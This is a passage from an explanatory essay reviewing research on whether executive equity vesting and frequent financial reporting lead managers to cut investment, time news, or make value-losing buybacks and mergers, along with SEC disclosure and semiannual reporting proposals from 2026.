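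Seasonal patterns specific to a company are a timing problem that is harder to dismiss. Companies tend to make grants in the same month every year, so their equity tends to vest in the same quarter every year. Suppose a company grants stock every February and, for unrelated reasons, always finishes its big building projects in December. Its investment will drop in the first quarter each year, just as equity vests, and recover afterwards. The quarter baselines remove only the seasonal patterns that companies share, and keeping only older grants doesn't help because those vest in February too. A seasonal pattern would also produce the recovery in later quarters that Edmans and colleagues take as a sign of short-termism. A stricter test would compare a February when a large batch vests with a February at the same company when little does. Seasonality less easily explains why the effect varies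 with the age of the chief executive and with who owns the stock.

### The companies that removed vesting periods

A change in accounting rules provides evidence that doesn't depend on the annual cycle of grants. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied 723 companies that eliminated the vesting periods on their chief executives' options.

The companies let options vest early to avoid an expense. FAS 123-R, an accounting rule adopted in 2004, made them deduct the cost of option pay from their reported profits. The rule also covered options granted years earlier that had not vested when it took effect. A company could avoid that part of the charge by letting all its old options vest before then. This let chief executives immediately exercise options they had expected to wait for. Their incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%, the largest such drop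 at these companies in ten years.

The rule applied from a company's first fiscal year starting after June 15, 2005, so the deadline depended on when its fiscal year ended. A company whose year ended on June 30 had to comply from July 1, 2005, while one whose year ended on May 31 had until June 1, 2006, because its previous year had started two weeks before the cutoff. Companies with year-ends from June to December mostly removed vesting periods in 2005, and those with year-ends from January to May were more likely to do so in 2006. Ladika and Sautner compare the two groups to see whether each cut investment in the year its deadline led it to remove vesting periods.

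Companies that removed vesting periods cut both research and capital spending, and total investment fell by $14 million at the median company. The cuts were larger where the chief executive's horizon had shortened more. Soon afterwards, these companies reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got.

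The $14 million is far more than the $1.8 million in the other study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies cover different companies and different events. The larger figure is the response when a chief executive's equity loses most of its vesting restrictions at once, rather than when a somewhat bigger batch than usual vests.

The study is persuasive because companies didn't choose their fiscal year-ends to influence option vesting in 2005. Year-ends aren't quite random, though. Many retailers close their books in January, after the holiday season, so comparing companies with early and late year-ends partly means comparing industries. Ladika and Sautner say that the two groups were otherwise highly similar. The charge for new option grants also took effect at the deadline, and a company expecting lower reported profits might trim its budget for that reason alone. But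 cuts were larger where horizons shortened most. General worry about the new rule wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, which suggests that vesting itself mattered.

These companies removed their vesting periods to make reported earnings look better, and companies that care so much about reported earnings may also be unusually ready to cut investment. The calendar can explain when they acted, but they may still not be typical of companies that kept their vesting periods.

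Still, the two studies have different weaknesses. A company's seasonal patterns can't easily explain the investment changes around a one-off deadline, and the accounting rule can't explain those in 2007 to 2010. I therefore think vesting leads some chief executives to invest less, at least for a while.

### Cutting waste or cutting good projects

It is much less certain that these cuts hurt shareholders. Managers may spend too much on expanding their companies when left alone. If so, a chief executive who is about to sell shares has a good reason to cut waste, because a better-run company will be worth more when she sells. The short-term price rise that Ladika and Sautner found fits this explanation about as well as short-termism. The evidence would favour short-termism if the price later fell back, and waste-cutting if it stayed up.

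Edmans and colleagues can see how much a company invests but not how good its projects are, so they test only indirectly whether investment cuts are efficient. They reason that an executive trying to improve efficiency would cut other costs too. But they find that vesting equity has no significant relationship with sales growth, or with either the cost of goods or operating expenses relative to sales. This is evidence against a general efficiency drive, but it is consistent with executives dropping only their worst investment projects.

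They also divide the companies by who owns them. Large investors have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so a quick boost to earnings should impress them less. The estimated effect on the broadest measure of investment is −0.437 where institutions own a small share of the stock and −0.069, statistically indistinguishable from zero, where they own a large share. The pattern is similar for shareholders with stakes of at least 1%. This is what Stein's theory would predict for better-informed investors. But large shareholders may also have already stopped wasteful investment, leaving less to cut when the equity vests. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency explanation makes no clear prediction here.

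On the broadest measure, the effect is −0.397 for older chief executives and almost zero for younger ones. Edmans and colleagues argue that a younger executive has more to lose from cutting good projects because she will still be looking for jobs when the damage shows. It is less obvious why she would avoid cutting bad ones. In Narayanan's theory, by contrast, less experienced managers are more eager for quick results because they want to build a reputation. Both could be true if young managers feel that pressure all the time and vesting dates add little to it. However, the difference between the age groups is not significant on the study's other combined measure, so this evidence is weak.

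The recovery in later quarters may be the best clue to why executives cut investment. A manager who had cancelled a wasteful project would have no reason to start it again once her shares had vested. If the recovery is real and not seasonal, the projects were probably worth doing. Edmans and colleagues lean toward the short-termism explanation but say they can't conclusively rule out efficiency. They add that a pay contract might be the best available even if it leads to some underinvestment, because making executives wait longer for their shares also has drawbacks.

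### Would the SEC's new rules remove the data?

Researchers could settle some of this with more years of data, especially from the period since restricted stock overtook options. They would need companies to keep reporting each award separately, but on November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed rewriting the disclosure rules.

For chief executives, the proposal would keep the essential information and might make it easier to use. The SEC (2026) says that three new tables would replace the four main ones, partly so that investors can track awards through their life. A Status of Equity Awards Table would follow each award from its grant until it vests, lapses or, for an option, is exercised, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The table would show every year how much of the award had vested, so researchers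 might no longer need to calculate this by subtraction. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also require machine-readable tagging of the data.

Researchers can't build a quarterly measure from yearly amounts alone, however. They need vesting dates, or at least the grant and expiry dates from which Edmans and colleagues inferred them. Under the current rules, companies give the vesting dates of outstanding awards in footnotes. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that the proposal would remove many prescriptive footnote requirements, although companies would still have to disclose material information. The new table would have columns for each award's terms and status. If those terms include the relevant dates, studies of chief executives could continue much as before. If they don't, researchers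 would know the year in which a batch vested but often not the quarter.

The clearer loss is that most companies would report on only two executives, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of the five or more they report on now. Anyone studying whether heads of research cut projects before their own shares vest would have to rely on companies that volunteer the information. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that does so must complete all three tables for that executive.

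The new SEC rules are not final, and Morrison Foerster notes that the existing ones still apply. If the SEC adopts the new rules in 2027, the firm says, companies with calendar fiscal years would first have to follow them in the proxy statements they send to shareholders in 2029, though they could choose to do so a year earlier.

A separate SEC proposal from earlier in 2026 could matter more for research on smaller companies. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* explains that these companies would still publish a table of the awards outstanding at the end of the year. But Troutman's *Appendix B Proxy Compensation Disclosure Obligations Under New Rules* (2026) shows that they would no longer have to publish the table of new grants or the one listing options exercised and stock vested. Researchers could probably still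 reconstruct most option vesting by comparing consecutive year-end tables and treating any batch that appears for the first time as a new grant. Restricted stock would be harder to track, because without the number of vested shares, which Edmans and colleagues took directly from company reports, a fall in unvested shares could mean either that they vested or that the executive forfeited them. How much smaller companies end up reporting will depend on how the SEC combines its two proposals.

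## What else do executives do around vesting dates?

A chief executive whose shares vest in March can try to raise the share price by then without cutting research spending. She can save a good announcement until then, talk up the quarter's earnings, have the company buy back its own stock, or announce a merger. Some of these cost shareholders almost nothing. Buybacks and mergers may cost them more, which economists can check by following the share price for years afterwards.

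### Saving good news for the right month

Suppose a chief executive signs a big customer in late January, and her shares vest on March 1. Companies publish earnings and hold annual meetings on a fairly fixed timetable, but she can usually choose when to announce a customer, a product or a special dividend. If she waits until the end of February, she can sell while the news is fresh. The announcement may raise the price because it is good news, or because small investors tend to buy stocks that catch their attention.

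*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) examines 337,547 news items that companies released between 2002 and 2011. (Alex Edmans also co-wrote the study of vesting and investment.) In months when chief executives are expected to sell shares because their equity is vesting, companies release 0.57 more discretionary news items, or 20% of the monthly average of 2.79. News on a fixed timetable doesn't increase.

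The 20% figure applies to executives who sell because their equity vests. The average difference between vesting months and other months is smaller. As in the investment study, the researchers use vesting to predict sales, and vesting raises the chance of a sale in a given month by only 11 percentage points. Multiplying 0.57 by 0.11 gives about 0.06 extra items per vesting month, or one for every sixteen vesting months.

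Companies release less discretionary news in the months before and after a vesting month, which suggests that executives are moving announcements rather than inventing them. To measure tone, the researchers counted positive and negative words in summaries of the news. Only positive items become more common in vesting months, and negative items don't become rarer, so there is no sign that executives hide bad news until they have sold their shares.

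As with investment, a company's own seasonal pattern could produce this result. Edmans and colleagues looked for extra news six months after vesting and found none, but that test would not detect a pattern such as a product launch every March, when the stock vests. Options that are well "out of the money", with an exercise price at least 5% above the share price, provide a better check. They vest on a similar calendar but give the executive no reason to sell. The researchers found no significant increase in news in months when only such options vest.

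When a company releases discretionary news in a vesting month, its stock returns 0.40% more over 16 days than the market's movements would predict, but only 0.25% more over 31 days, so some of the rise is temporary. The rise also partly fades in other months, from 0.29% to 0.19%. The extra daily trading volume over the first two days is about ten times the size of a typical chief executive's sale, so she can sell without pushing the price down much. Half of chief executives' first sales after such news come within five days.

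A 0.40% gain on the $5.26 million of equity that vests in an average year is worth $21,040 to the chief executive. The researchers say this is small compared with the value of the company and don't claim to have found a major conflict with shareholders. The people who lose are mostly those who sold their shares before the delayed good news came out or bought at the temporary peak. Suppliers and employees may also have made decisions without the delayed news, but they learn good news sooner when an executive brings it forward.

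### Guidance, narrow beats and accruals

An investment cut in the first quarter helps an executive who sells shares in March only if investors learn about the extra profit before she sells. The company won't report the quarter's earnings until April or later, but she can have it issue earnings guidance, its own profit forecast, before her sale.

In the investment study, Edmans and colleagues find that companies are more likely to issue positive guidance in quarters when more equity vests, but no more likely to issue negative guidance. Analysts raise their forecasts in the same quarter. Chief executives often sell shares just after positive guidance, although this is partly because many companies let insiders trade only after such announcements.

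Guidance also helps explain why companies more often beat forecasts by a cent or less when more equity vests. The executive wants forecasts to be as high as possible while she sells her shares, but not so high that the company misses them. If spending cuts have raised earnings from $1.90 to $1.96 a share, she might lead analysts to expect $1.95. The company then beats the forecast by a cent, after she has sold at a price that already reflected most of the good news.

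She can also raise reported profit without changing the business at all, through accruals. These are accounting adjustments that shift profit between periods, such as recording a sale before the customer pays or setting aside less money for bad debts. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, study how pay horizons vary between companies, using a measure they call pay duration. It is an average of the time until each part of an executive's pay vests, weighted by value:

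*D* = (*v*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + …),

where *v* is the value of each part and *t* the years until it vests. Cash counts as zero years. If a chief executive gets $1 million in cash and $1.2 million in stock that all vests after three years, her pay duration is 1.6 years. If the stock vests in three equal yearly batches, it is 1.1 years.

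Gopalan and colleagues find that companies with longer pay durations make fewer accruals that increase earnings. This is weaker evidence than the studies of vesting dates provide. Duration depends partly on the current year's grants, which the board chose knowing the company's prospects. Duration also tends to be longer at companies that are less risky or whose stock has recently done well, and these companies may have less reason to inflate their earnings.

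Pay duration may also affect how readily managers disclose bad news. In *Managers' Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*, Cheng, Cho and Kim find that managers with longer pay durations issue more bad-news earnings forecasts, especially at companies with weak governance. An executive who can't sell shares for years gains little by keeping quiet about a problem that will come out anyway.

### Buybacks and mergers

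In a buyback, or repurchase, a company uses its cash to buy its own shares from investors. Its share price typically rises when it announces the buyback. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) reports an average rise of 1.8% over three days, compared with 0.92% when a company announces that it will merge with or acquire another.

They matched vesting equity to buybacks and mergers month by month from 2006 to 2015. They collected the buyback data by hand from company filings and left out mergers worth less than $5 million. Each sample has about 280,000 firm-CEO-months. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity, with returns measured relative to the whole stock market.

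| | Buybacks | Mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in an average month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Change in that chance | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Return in the first year afterwards | −0.44% | −0.25% |
| Second year | −0.44% | −0.24% |
| Third year | −0.19% | not significant |
| Fourth year | not significant | not significant |

The changes in probability are small, about one-twentieth of the usual rate for buybacks and less for mergers. The buyback result still holds when the sample includes only quarters in which investment didn't fall, so firms aren't just spending money saved on research.

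All-cash mergers become more common around vesting dates. Investors tend to prefer these deals, which raise the acquirer's share price by 1.42% on average, compared with 0.45% for all-stock deals. Vesting has no significant link to deals that use stock.

The researchers use Bazaarvoice to show how such a deal can pay off for insiders. It acquired PowerReviews in June 2012, its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The stock fell below $7 after the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit in January 2013, which eventually forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews. According to internal messages, the aim was "elimination of our primary competitor", but analysts had discussed the deal at length without mentioning antitrust. The executives may have suspected a lawsuit was coming, but they may also have hoped to keep a profitable monopoly,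 and the case doesn't show that vesting prompted the deal.

### Why returns reveal more than investment

The investment data don't show whether executives cut good projects or bad ones, and the later share price doesn't help much in telling which. Companies report investment only once a quarter, with no clear announcement date, and many other decisions affect the price over the next three years.

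Buybacks are easier to judge because the company is buying something with a market price. If the price later falls relative to other stocks, the company paid too much, whatever caused the fall. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has 20 million shares, so the true value of each share is $50. If it spends $100 million on a buyback at a market price of $60, it retires 1.67 million shares, and the remaining ones are worth $49.09 each. At $40, it retires 2.5 million, and the rest are worth $51.43 each.

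In the first case, the shareholders who stay lose $16.7 million, and those who sold gain the same amount. An overpriced buyback therefore moves money between shareholders. It destroys value only if the company gave up a better use of the money.

The table's three yearly figures for buybacks add up to about 1.1%, which is an estimate of how overpriced the stock was, not of how much harm the buyback did. A company that buys back stock in a given month typically retires about 0.4% of its shares. At the study's average company value of $5.5 billion, that is roughly $23 million of stock, and overpaying by 1.1% would cost the remaining shareholders about $250,000.

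With mergers, the later return comes closer to measuring the damage, because a merger may be the biggest decision a company ever makes and has an exact announcement date. Goodwill write-downs offer some further evidence. Goodwill is the amount an acquirer pays above the fair value of the assets it can identify, and the acquirer must write it down if the business later looks less valuable. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity goes with extra write-downs of 0.38% of the deal's price over four years. The difference is real, but small compared with the average write-down of 15%.

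Two other findings make it hard to believe that these executives bought back stock because it was cheap. Buybacks by companies with more vesting equity tend to follow a month of above-market returns. Chief executives also sell more of their own shares in the two days after announcing a buyback (0.008% of the company) than in the two days before (0.003%). Company policy may explain part of this difference, since many companies restrict when insiders can trade and may allow them to trade after the announcement. But an executive who thinks the stock is cheap would normally wait to sell her own shares.

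### What the British study found

The UK government commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate whether executives use buybacks to hit earnings-per-share targets. If a company retires 2% of its shares and its profit stays the same, earnings per share rise by about 2%, which could be enough to trigger a payout. PwC's *Share Repurchases, Executive Pay and Investment* (2019), on which Edmans was an adviser, covered companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, from 2007 to 2017.

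No company in the sample hit a target that it would have missed without a buyback. PwC examined the ten companies that missed their targets most narrowly and found that the buyback had a negligible effect in nine of them. Buybacks also showed no relationship with investment. In a survey of 73 senior executives, long-term incentive plans ranked last among the reasons for a buyback, scoring 1.5 out of 5 for importance, while the availability of good investments scored 3.3.

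In one comparison, however, companies on course to narrowly miss their target bought back more stock than those on course to hit it. The average difference was 1.1% of total assets, but it was significant only at the 10% level and came largely from a few large buybacks. PwC also found lower investment at companies with earnings-per-share targets, though not in all of its models, and it could not tell whether the targets caused this.

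The study is good evidence against the claim that British executives routinely use buybacks to earn bonuses. It has less bearing on vesting dates, because an executive about to sell shares can gain from the price rise when a buyback is announced, even if the buyback is far too small to move earnings per share. In its own review of earlier research, PwC accepts that there is causal evidence linking vesting equity to buybacks, and describes the effects as small.

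PwC also cites research showing that stocks do better than expected in the years after a buyback, in both Britain and the United States. This is compatible with the vesting results, because the average buyback may well be a good purchase even if those made when a lot of equity is vesting are worse.

### How far to trust the return tests

Long-run returns are hard to measure precisely because the researcher has to estimate what a stock would have returned without the event. An error of 0.04% a month in that estimate adds up to about 0.5% a year, which is as large as the buyback effect. Edmans and colleagues therefore use three benchmarks: the market, the company's industry, and a portfolio of companies with similar size, valuation and recent returns. The buyback result holds for the first two years with all three.

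The merger result is less robust. Three benchmarks and four years give twelve estimates, all negative, but only five are statistically significant, and only one of those five uses the portfolio of similar companies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because they measure the same deals three ways. The main tests compound each stock's return over a year and then subtract the benchmark's. When the researchers instead subtract the benchmark's return each month and add up the differences, the effect lasts for one year instead of up to four.

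The estimates have also shrunk since a 2019 draft of the paper, which put the first-year shortfall at 1.11% for buybacks and 0.79% for mergers, more than twice the final figures. The draft used quarterly data, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but the older numbers are probably too high.

A more serious worry is that vesting equity is worth more when the share price is high, and stocks that have risen a long way may simply fall back. The regressions make this worse by comparing each month with the same company's average over the whole period, including later months. Even if prices moved at random, a price above that average would tend to fall afterwards.

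One of the simpler tests avoids this problem. It takes companies that bought back stock in a month when their vesting equity was in the top fifth of all companies, and compares their returns with those of similar companies. The stocks lag by between 1.0% and 1.6% in the second year, whether the top fifth is defined this way, within each company or across the whole sample. For buybacks, the low returns probably aren't just a statistical artefact, though some of them may still reflect ordinary reversals that matching on the previous year's return doesn't remove.

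Return tests can also miss harm altogether. If investors anticipate the short-termism, as in Stein's model, the price already reflects it when the manager sells, so later returns are normal even though the company has lost value. Low returns after a buyback therefore mean that investors overlooked something. They could easily overlook vesting, because working out an executive's schedule takes a lot of digging through filings. The news study also suggests that they do. Prices rise more on announcements in vesting months than in other months, whereas wary investors would discount the vesting-month announcements.

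### Small batches and large ones

Executives seem to need less vesting equity to prompt an action when the action involves less effort and risk. They release more discretionary news when any equity vests, even a small batch. Changing the date of an announcement is legal, takes little effort and does little lasting harm to the company, so it is worth doing for a modest share sale.

For buybacks and mergers, the amount of equity vesting matters much more. Edmans and colleagues find only weak results when they test whether any equity is vesting that month. When they drop the months with no vesting and compare larger batches with smaller ones, the link between vesting and poor returns after mergers becomes much stronger. A bad merger can destroy far more value than a badly timed press release. The chief executive can also lose her job, and the shares she still has to keep can fall in value, so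 she would need a large sale to justify the risk.

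## Does scoring companies more often make managers short-sighted?

The share price matters a lot to a chief executive on the day her shares vest, and how often her company reports its results affects what investors know on that day. A company can set vesting and reporting frequency separately. It could report every month and still make her hold her shares for ten years, or report once a year and let her sell tomorrow. Longer vesting makes later prices count for more, as do the longer periods over which proxy advisers (firms that advise shareholders on their votes) now assess pay. Less frequent reporting doesn't change how she is paid, but it removes some of the early figures that move the price.

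### What an extra report does

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) models a manager who can choose a quick project, a slow project or neither. Both projects cost the same. The slow one is worth more in any business conditions, but the quick one brings in more cash at first. Each project is worth more than it costs only in good conditions. The manager has a rough forecast of the conditions. Investors can't see her forecast or which project she picked.

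Suppose a manager can choose between a quick project and a slow one, each costing $10 million. In good conditions, the quick project would typically bring in $6 million in each half of the year, and the slow one $3 million in the first half and $11 million in the second. If the company reports only at the end of the year, investors would see $14 million from the slow project or $12 million from the quick one, so the manager has no reason to avoid the slow project. If the company also reports at mid-year, they would see $3 million from the slow project or $6 million from the quick one. Investors take higher early takings as a sign of good conditions, so she could raise the mid-year share price by choosing the quick project without telling investors. The year-end report would correct much of their mistake, but some shareholders would have sold by then.

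The manager maximises

α*E*(*P*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − α)*E*(*P*<sub>2</sub>),

where *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the share prices after the first and second reports, and α is the chance that a shareholder sells after the first. If α is high enough, she picks the quick project. As in Stein's model, investors see this coming, so nobody is fooled and the company is simply worth less.

Unlike Stein's manager, this manager wants nothing for herself. She does what her current shareholders would want, so she can become short-sighted without any change to her pay. This happens only if those shareholders are impatient and investors can't see which project she has chosen, just as they can't see the borrowing in Stein's model.

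The early report has the benefit of discouraging bad projects. Without it, a manager with a poor forecast might invest anyway, because shareholders who plan to sell at mid-year would do so before the results appeared. If the company reports early, the share price will probably reflect a bad project sooner, so she has less reason to start one. Gigler and colleagues therefore find that more frequent reporting is better in some conditions and worse in others.

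Companies that report less often may still be judged early, because investors have other sources of information. In a doctoral dissertation, Kim shows that less frequent reporting can even make managers more short-sighted if the reports are noisy enough, because it leads to more trading by well-informed investors.

### American companies from 1950 to 1970

All US public companies now have to report quarterly, so there is no current comparison group. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) therefore studies the decades when the rules were changing. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. The stock exchanges also had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange asked for quarterly reports in 1929, and 90% of its active domestic companies were complying before the SEC's 1955 rule.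 The American Stock Exchange did not ask for quarterly reports until 1962.

Different companies therefore had to start reporting more often in different years. Kraft and colleagues compare the change in investment at these companies with the change over the same years at companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession.

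Companies that had to report more often cut their annual investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets. They had been investing around 9%, so this was a cut of roughly a fifth, and it lasted at least five years. The cut is many times the 0.2% that Edmans and colleagues associate with an unusually large batch of vesting equity, though a permanent rule change should have more effect than one batch.

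After the cuts, the companies' sales grew more slowly and they earned less on each dollar of assets. If frequent reports had helped shareholders by stopping managers from wasting money, the companies should have produced as much as before with fewer assets. The cuts came mainly in industries where capital spending takes longer to raise profits, and Kraft and colleagues found no similar fall in inventories, cash or other assets that pay off quickly.

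A company that was simply running out of opportunities would also invest less and grow more slowly, so the weaker sales are not strong evidence of short-sightedness. The difference between industries is better evidence, as is the fact that the two groups' investment had moved together before the change and that the result held after allowing for each industry's good and bad years. But Kraft and colleagues had no data on managers' pay in this period, so they could not check whether managers with more stock to sell cut investment more. Because most New York Stock Exchange companies already reported quarterly, the results probably describe smaller companies listed elsewhere.

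More frequent reporting seems to have helped investors over much the same period. *Does More Frequent Financial Reporting Bring the Future Forward?* used data from 1954 to 1972 and found that share prices came to reflect companies' future earnings better, according to the American Accounting Association's summary. This is compatible with short-termism. In the model of Gigler and colleagues, prices become better informed and managers avoid slow projects for the same reason. Future earnings would also be easier to predict if managers had switched to projects that pay off sooner.

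### Britain and the laboratory

Britain required quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found that these changes had no material effect on how much companies invested. While the rule was in force, more analysts covered the companies, and the analysts' forecasts were more accurate.

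But the British rule required much less than the American one. Companies could comply by describing in writing how business was going, and Kraft and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of affected companies gave no quarterly sales or earnings figures. In Gigler's model, a slow project looks bad because its early numbers are low, so a rule that didn't require numbers is a weak test of the theory. Still, Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus (2019) found no fall in investment in Singapore either, so the large American effect has yet to be found in another country.

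Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different countries and decades, but they are less realistic. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, Davis, Cox and colleagues (2025) had participants make investment decisions as managers and varied how often they had to report. Frequent reporting made participants only modestly more short-sighted, but it also failed to deliver its supposed benefit of reducing the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent. Letting participants announce non-binding plans did reduce overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. An earlier experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, described by Gigler and colleagues, tested experienced financial managers and found short-termism when frequent reporting was combined with intense pressure from the share price.

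Together these results make some effect on managers plausible, but they give little reason to expect an effect as large as a fifth of investment at today's companies.

### The SEC's half-yearly option

In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, alongside their annual report. CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, notes that companies could change their choice every year. The comment period closed on July 6. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, counted more than 220,000 comments and reported that all but a small fraction opposed the idea. The SEC has not issued a final rule. On November 24, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of Wharton professors'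 view that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates its harms.

Supporters of the proposal disagree about whether short-termism is a reason to adopt it. FCLTGlobal, which campaigns for long-term investing, argues that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports the proposal but rejects that argument. It stresses cost instead, citing the SEC's estimate that a company would save about $198,000 a year. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has mainly argued that the flexibility would encourage companies to go public.

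Opponents mostly worry about what investors would lose. CII, which represents large investors, points out in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that the SEC considered half-yearly reporting in 2019 and rejected it for reasons that still apply. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing financial advisers and analysts expect wider information gaps and higher costs for clients. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of law professors, adds that US law does not make companies announce all important news promptly, so regular reports matter more than they would under a system that did. Longer gaps between reports might also help an executive who is selling vested shares, because investors would take longer to learn what she already knows.

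The CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025) makes the most direct objection on short-termism, arguing that the timing of executive pay puts far more pressure on managers than the timing of reports. This is plausible, but the theory suggests the two reinforce each other. An early report tempts a manager only if she or her shareholders care about the early price, and selling shares early tempts her more if there is a new earnings figure to improve.

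The proposal might not remove that figure. Most companies announce their quarterly earnings in a press release before they file the official report, and they could continue to do so. The *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by academics who support the proposal, cites a study of more than 240,000 filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80% of the quarterly reports came out after the earnings announcement, and share prices barely reacted to them. The academics take this as evidence that investors would lose little. By the same reasoning, the change would do little to relieve the pressure on managers, because analysts would still forecast $1.90 a share and the company could still miss the forecast. Kraft and colleagues also cite a model by Edmans and co-authors in which managers would do better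 to disclose less but cannot credibly commit to doing so, so they disclose more and underinvest.

How much shareholders would gain from half-yearly reporting depends on which study is the better guide. As a rough calculation, for a company with $856 million of assets, the median in the vesting study, 1.5% of assets is about $12.8 million of investment a year. If half-yearly reporting restored that investment, and the projects were worth 5% more than they cost, shareholders would gain about $640,000 a year, over three times the saving in paperwork. If the British result is the better guide, they would gain only the saving in paperwork.

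### How much does short-termism cost the economy?

A company that drops a good project does less damage to the economy if a competitor or a start-up takes it up. Some economists doubt that there is much damage. In a Kent Clark Center survey, John Cochrane called short-termism a persistent myth and pointed out that the most highly priced stocks belong to companies making electric cars, rockets and AI. John Campbell saw no evidence that managers think further ahead in countries where companies report annually.

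The economist Steven Kaplan and the legal scholar Mark Roe doubt that short-termism has done serious harm. Kaplan notes that critics have accused American companies of it since around 1980. If the critics were right, the neglected investment should have hurt profits by now, but profits have been high. Roe adds that research spending has grown as a share of the US economy, and that capital investment has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets have less influence over companies. These arguments make catastrophic harm unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against moderate harm, because nobody can observe how much companies would have invested otherwise, and profits can be high for other reasons, such as weak competition.

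Comparing public companies with private ones, which have no share price to defend, suggests a much bigger problem. According to Kraft and colleagues, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that private companies invest more than public ones, by 3.7% to 6.8% of assets, and attributed the gap to short-termism caused by the stock market. But companies choose whether to list, often at a particular stage of their growth, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect investment. The private companies in Graham and colleagues' survey were also at least as willing as public ones to sacrifice value for smooth earnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stock market causes most short-termism.

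Schymik, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Capital (Mis)allocation, Incentives and Productivity*, attempt an economy-wide estimate. They study FAS 123-R, the accounting rule that prompted companies to remove vesting periods. The rule also made new options more expensive to report, so companies granted less equity and paid bigger cash bonuses. The researchers ask what this did to the kinds of things companies bought, which they rank by how much of their value they lose each year:

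| Land | Buildings | Machinery | Transport equipment | Research | Computers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The sample has 725 companies. Four-fifths of them were exposed to the rule because their chief executive held unexercised options in 2004. After the change, these companies shifted their spending towards assets that wear out quickly. Relative to the other companies, they invested 5% to 10% more in an asset for every 10 percentage points of extra depreciation. They also required a return about 0.4 percentage points higher on new projects, and their productivity fell.

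To turn this into a cost for the economy, Schymik and colleagues use a model in which a bonus on current profit leads a rational manager to act as if she valued the company's profits at

*x*<sub>0</sub> + β(δ*x*<sub>1</sub> + δ²*x*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is this year's profit, and δ is an ordinary discount factor, which gives profits less weight the later they arrive. The extra factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight on every future year relative to this one. In the model, the accounting change lowers β by 3% on average and real wages by 0.2% in the long run.

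That loss is small but lasting, and it comes from shortening the average time until executives' pay vested by only about two months, from roughly a year and a half. The total loss from short-termism could be several times larger. The estimate also depends on treating research as shorter-lived than buildings or machinery. A company that gave up a new factory to pay for research would therefore count as having become more short-sighted, yet the vesting studies treat research as the classic example of what a short-sighted manager cuts.

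## How long should pay be deferred, and what does deferral cost?

In the model of Schymik and colleagues, paying executives about two months sooner caused a small but lasting drop in wages. The obvious remedy is to defer pay for longer, either by lengthening the vesting period or by requiring executives to hold their shares after they vest. The choice matters most when an executive leaves, because she forfeits only her unvested shares.

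### Earn early, sell late

Bebchuk and Fried (2010) make the best-known case for holding periods in *Paying for Long-Term Performance*. At almost every company, executives can sell their shares as soon as the shares vest, and Bebchuk and Fried see no reason for the two dates to coincide. They argue that shares should vest once an executive has done the year's work that earns them, but that she should have to wait much longer to sell. In a 2009 draft, they suggest ten years after vesting. They add that a board that lets her sell immediately must keep granting her new stock to restore her incentives, which dilutes the other shareholders.

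Several dozen companies already made executives hold some stock until they left. Citigroup's top managers, for example, had to keep 75% of the net shares they received. Bebchuk and Fried object that under such a rule, a chief executive who thinks the stock is overpriced can resign to sell it. The most successful executives are the most tempted to resign, because they have the most stock locked up. In her last year or two, an executive also knows she can soon sell all her stock, so her horizon is short again.

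Any rule that ties selling to an event the executive controls has a similar flaw. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government did not let executives at firms it had rescued cash out restricted stock until their firms had repaid the government in full. This gave the executives a personal reason to have the firm repay, even if repayment left it short of capital.

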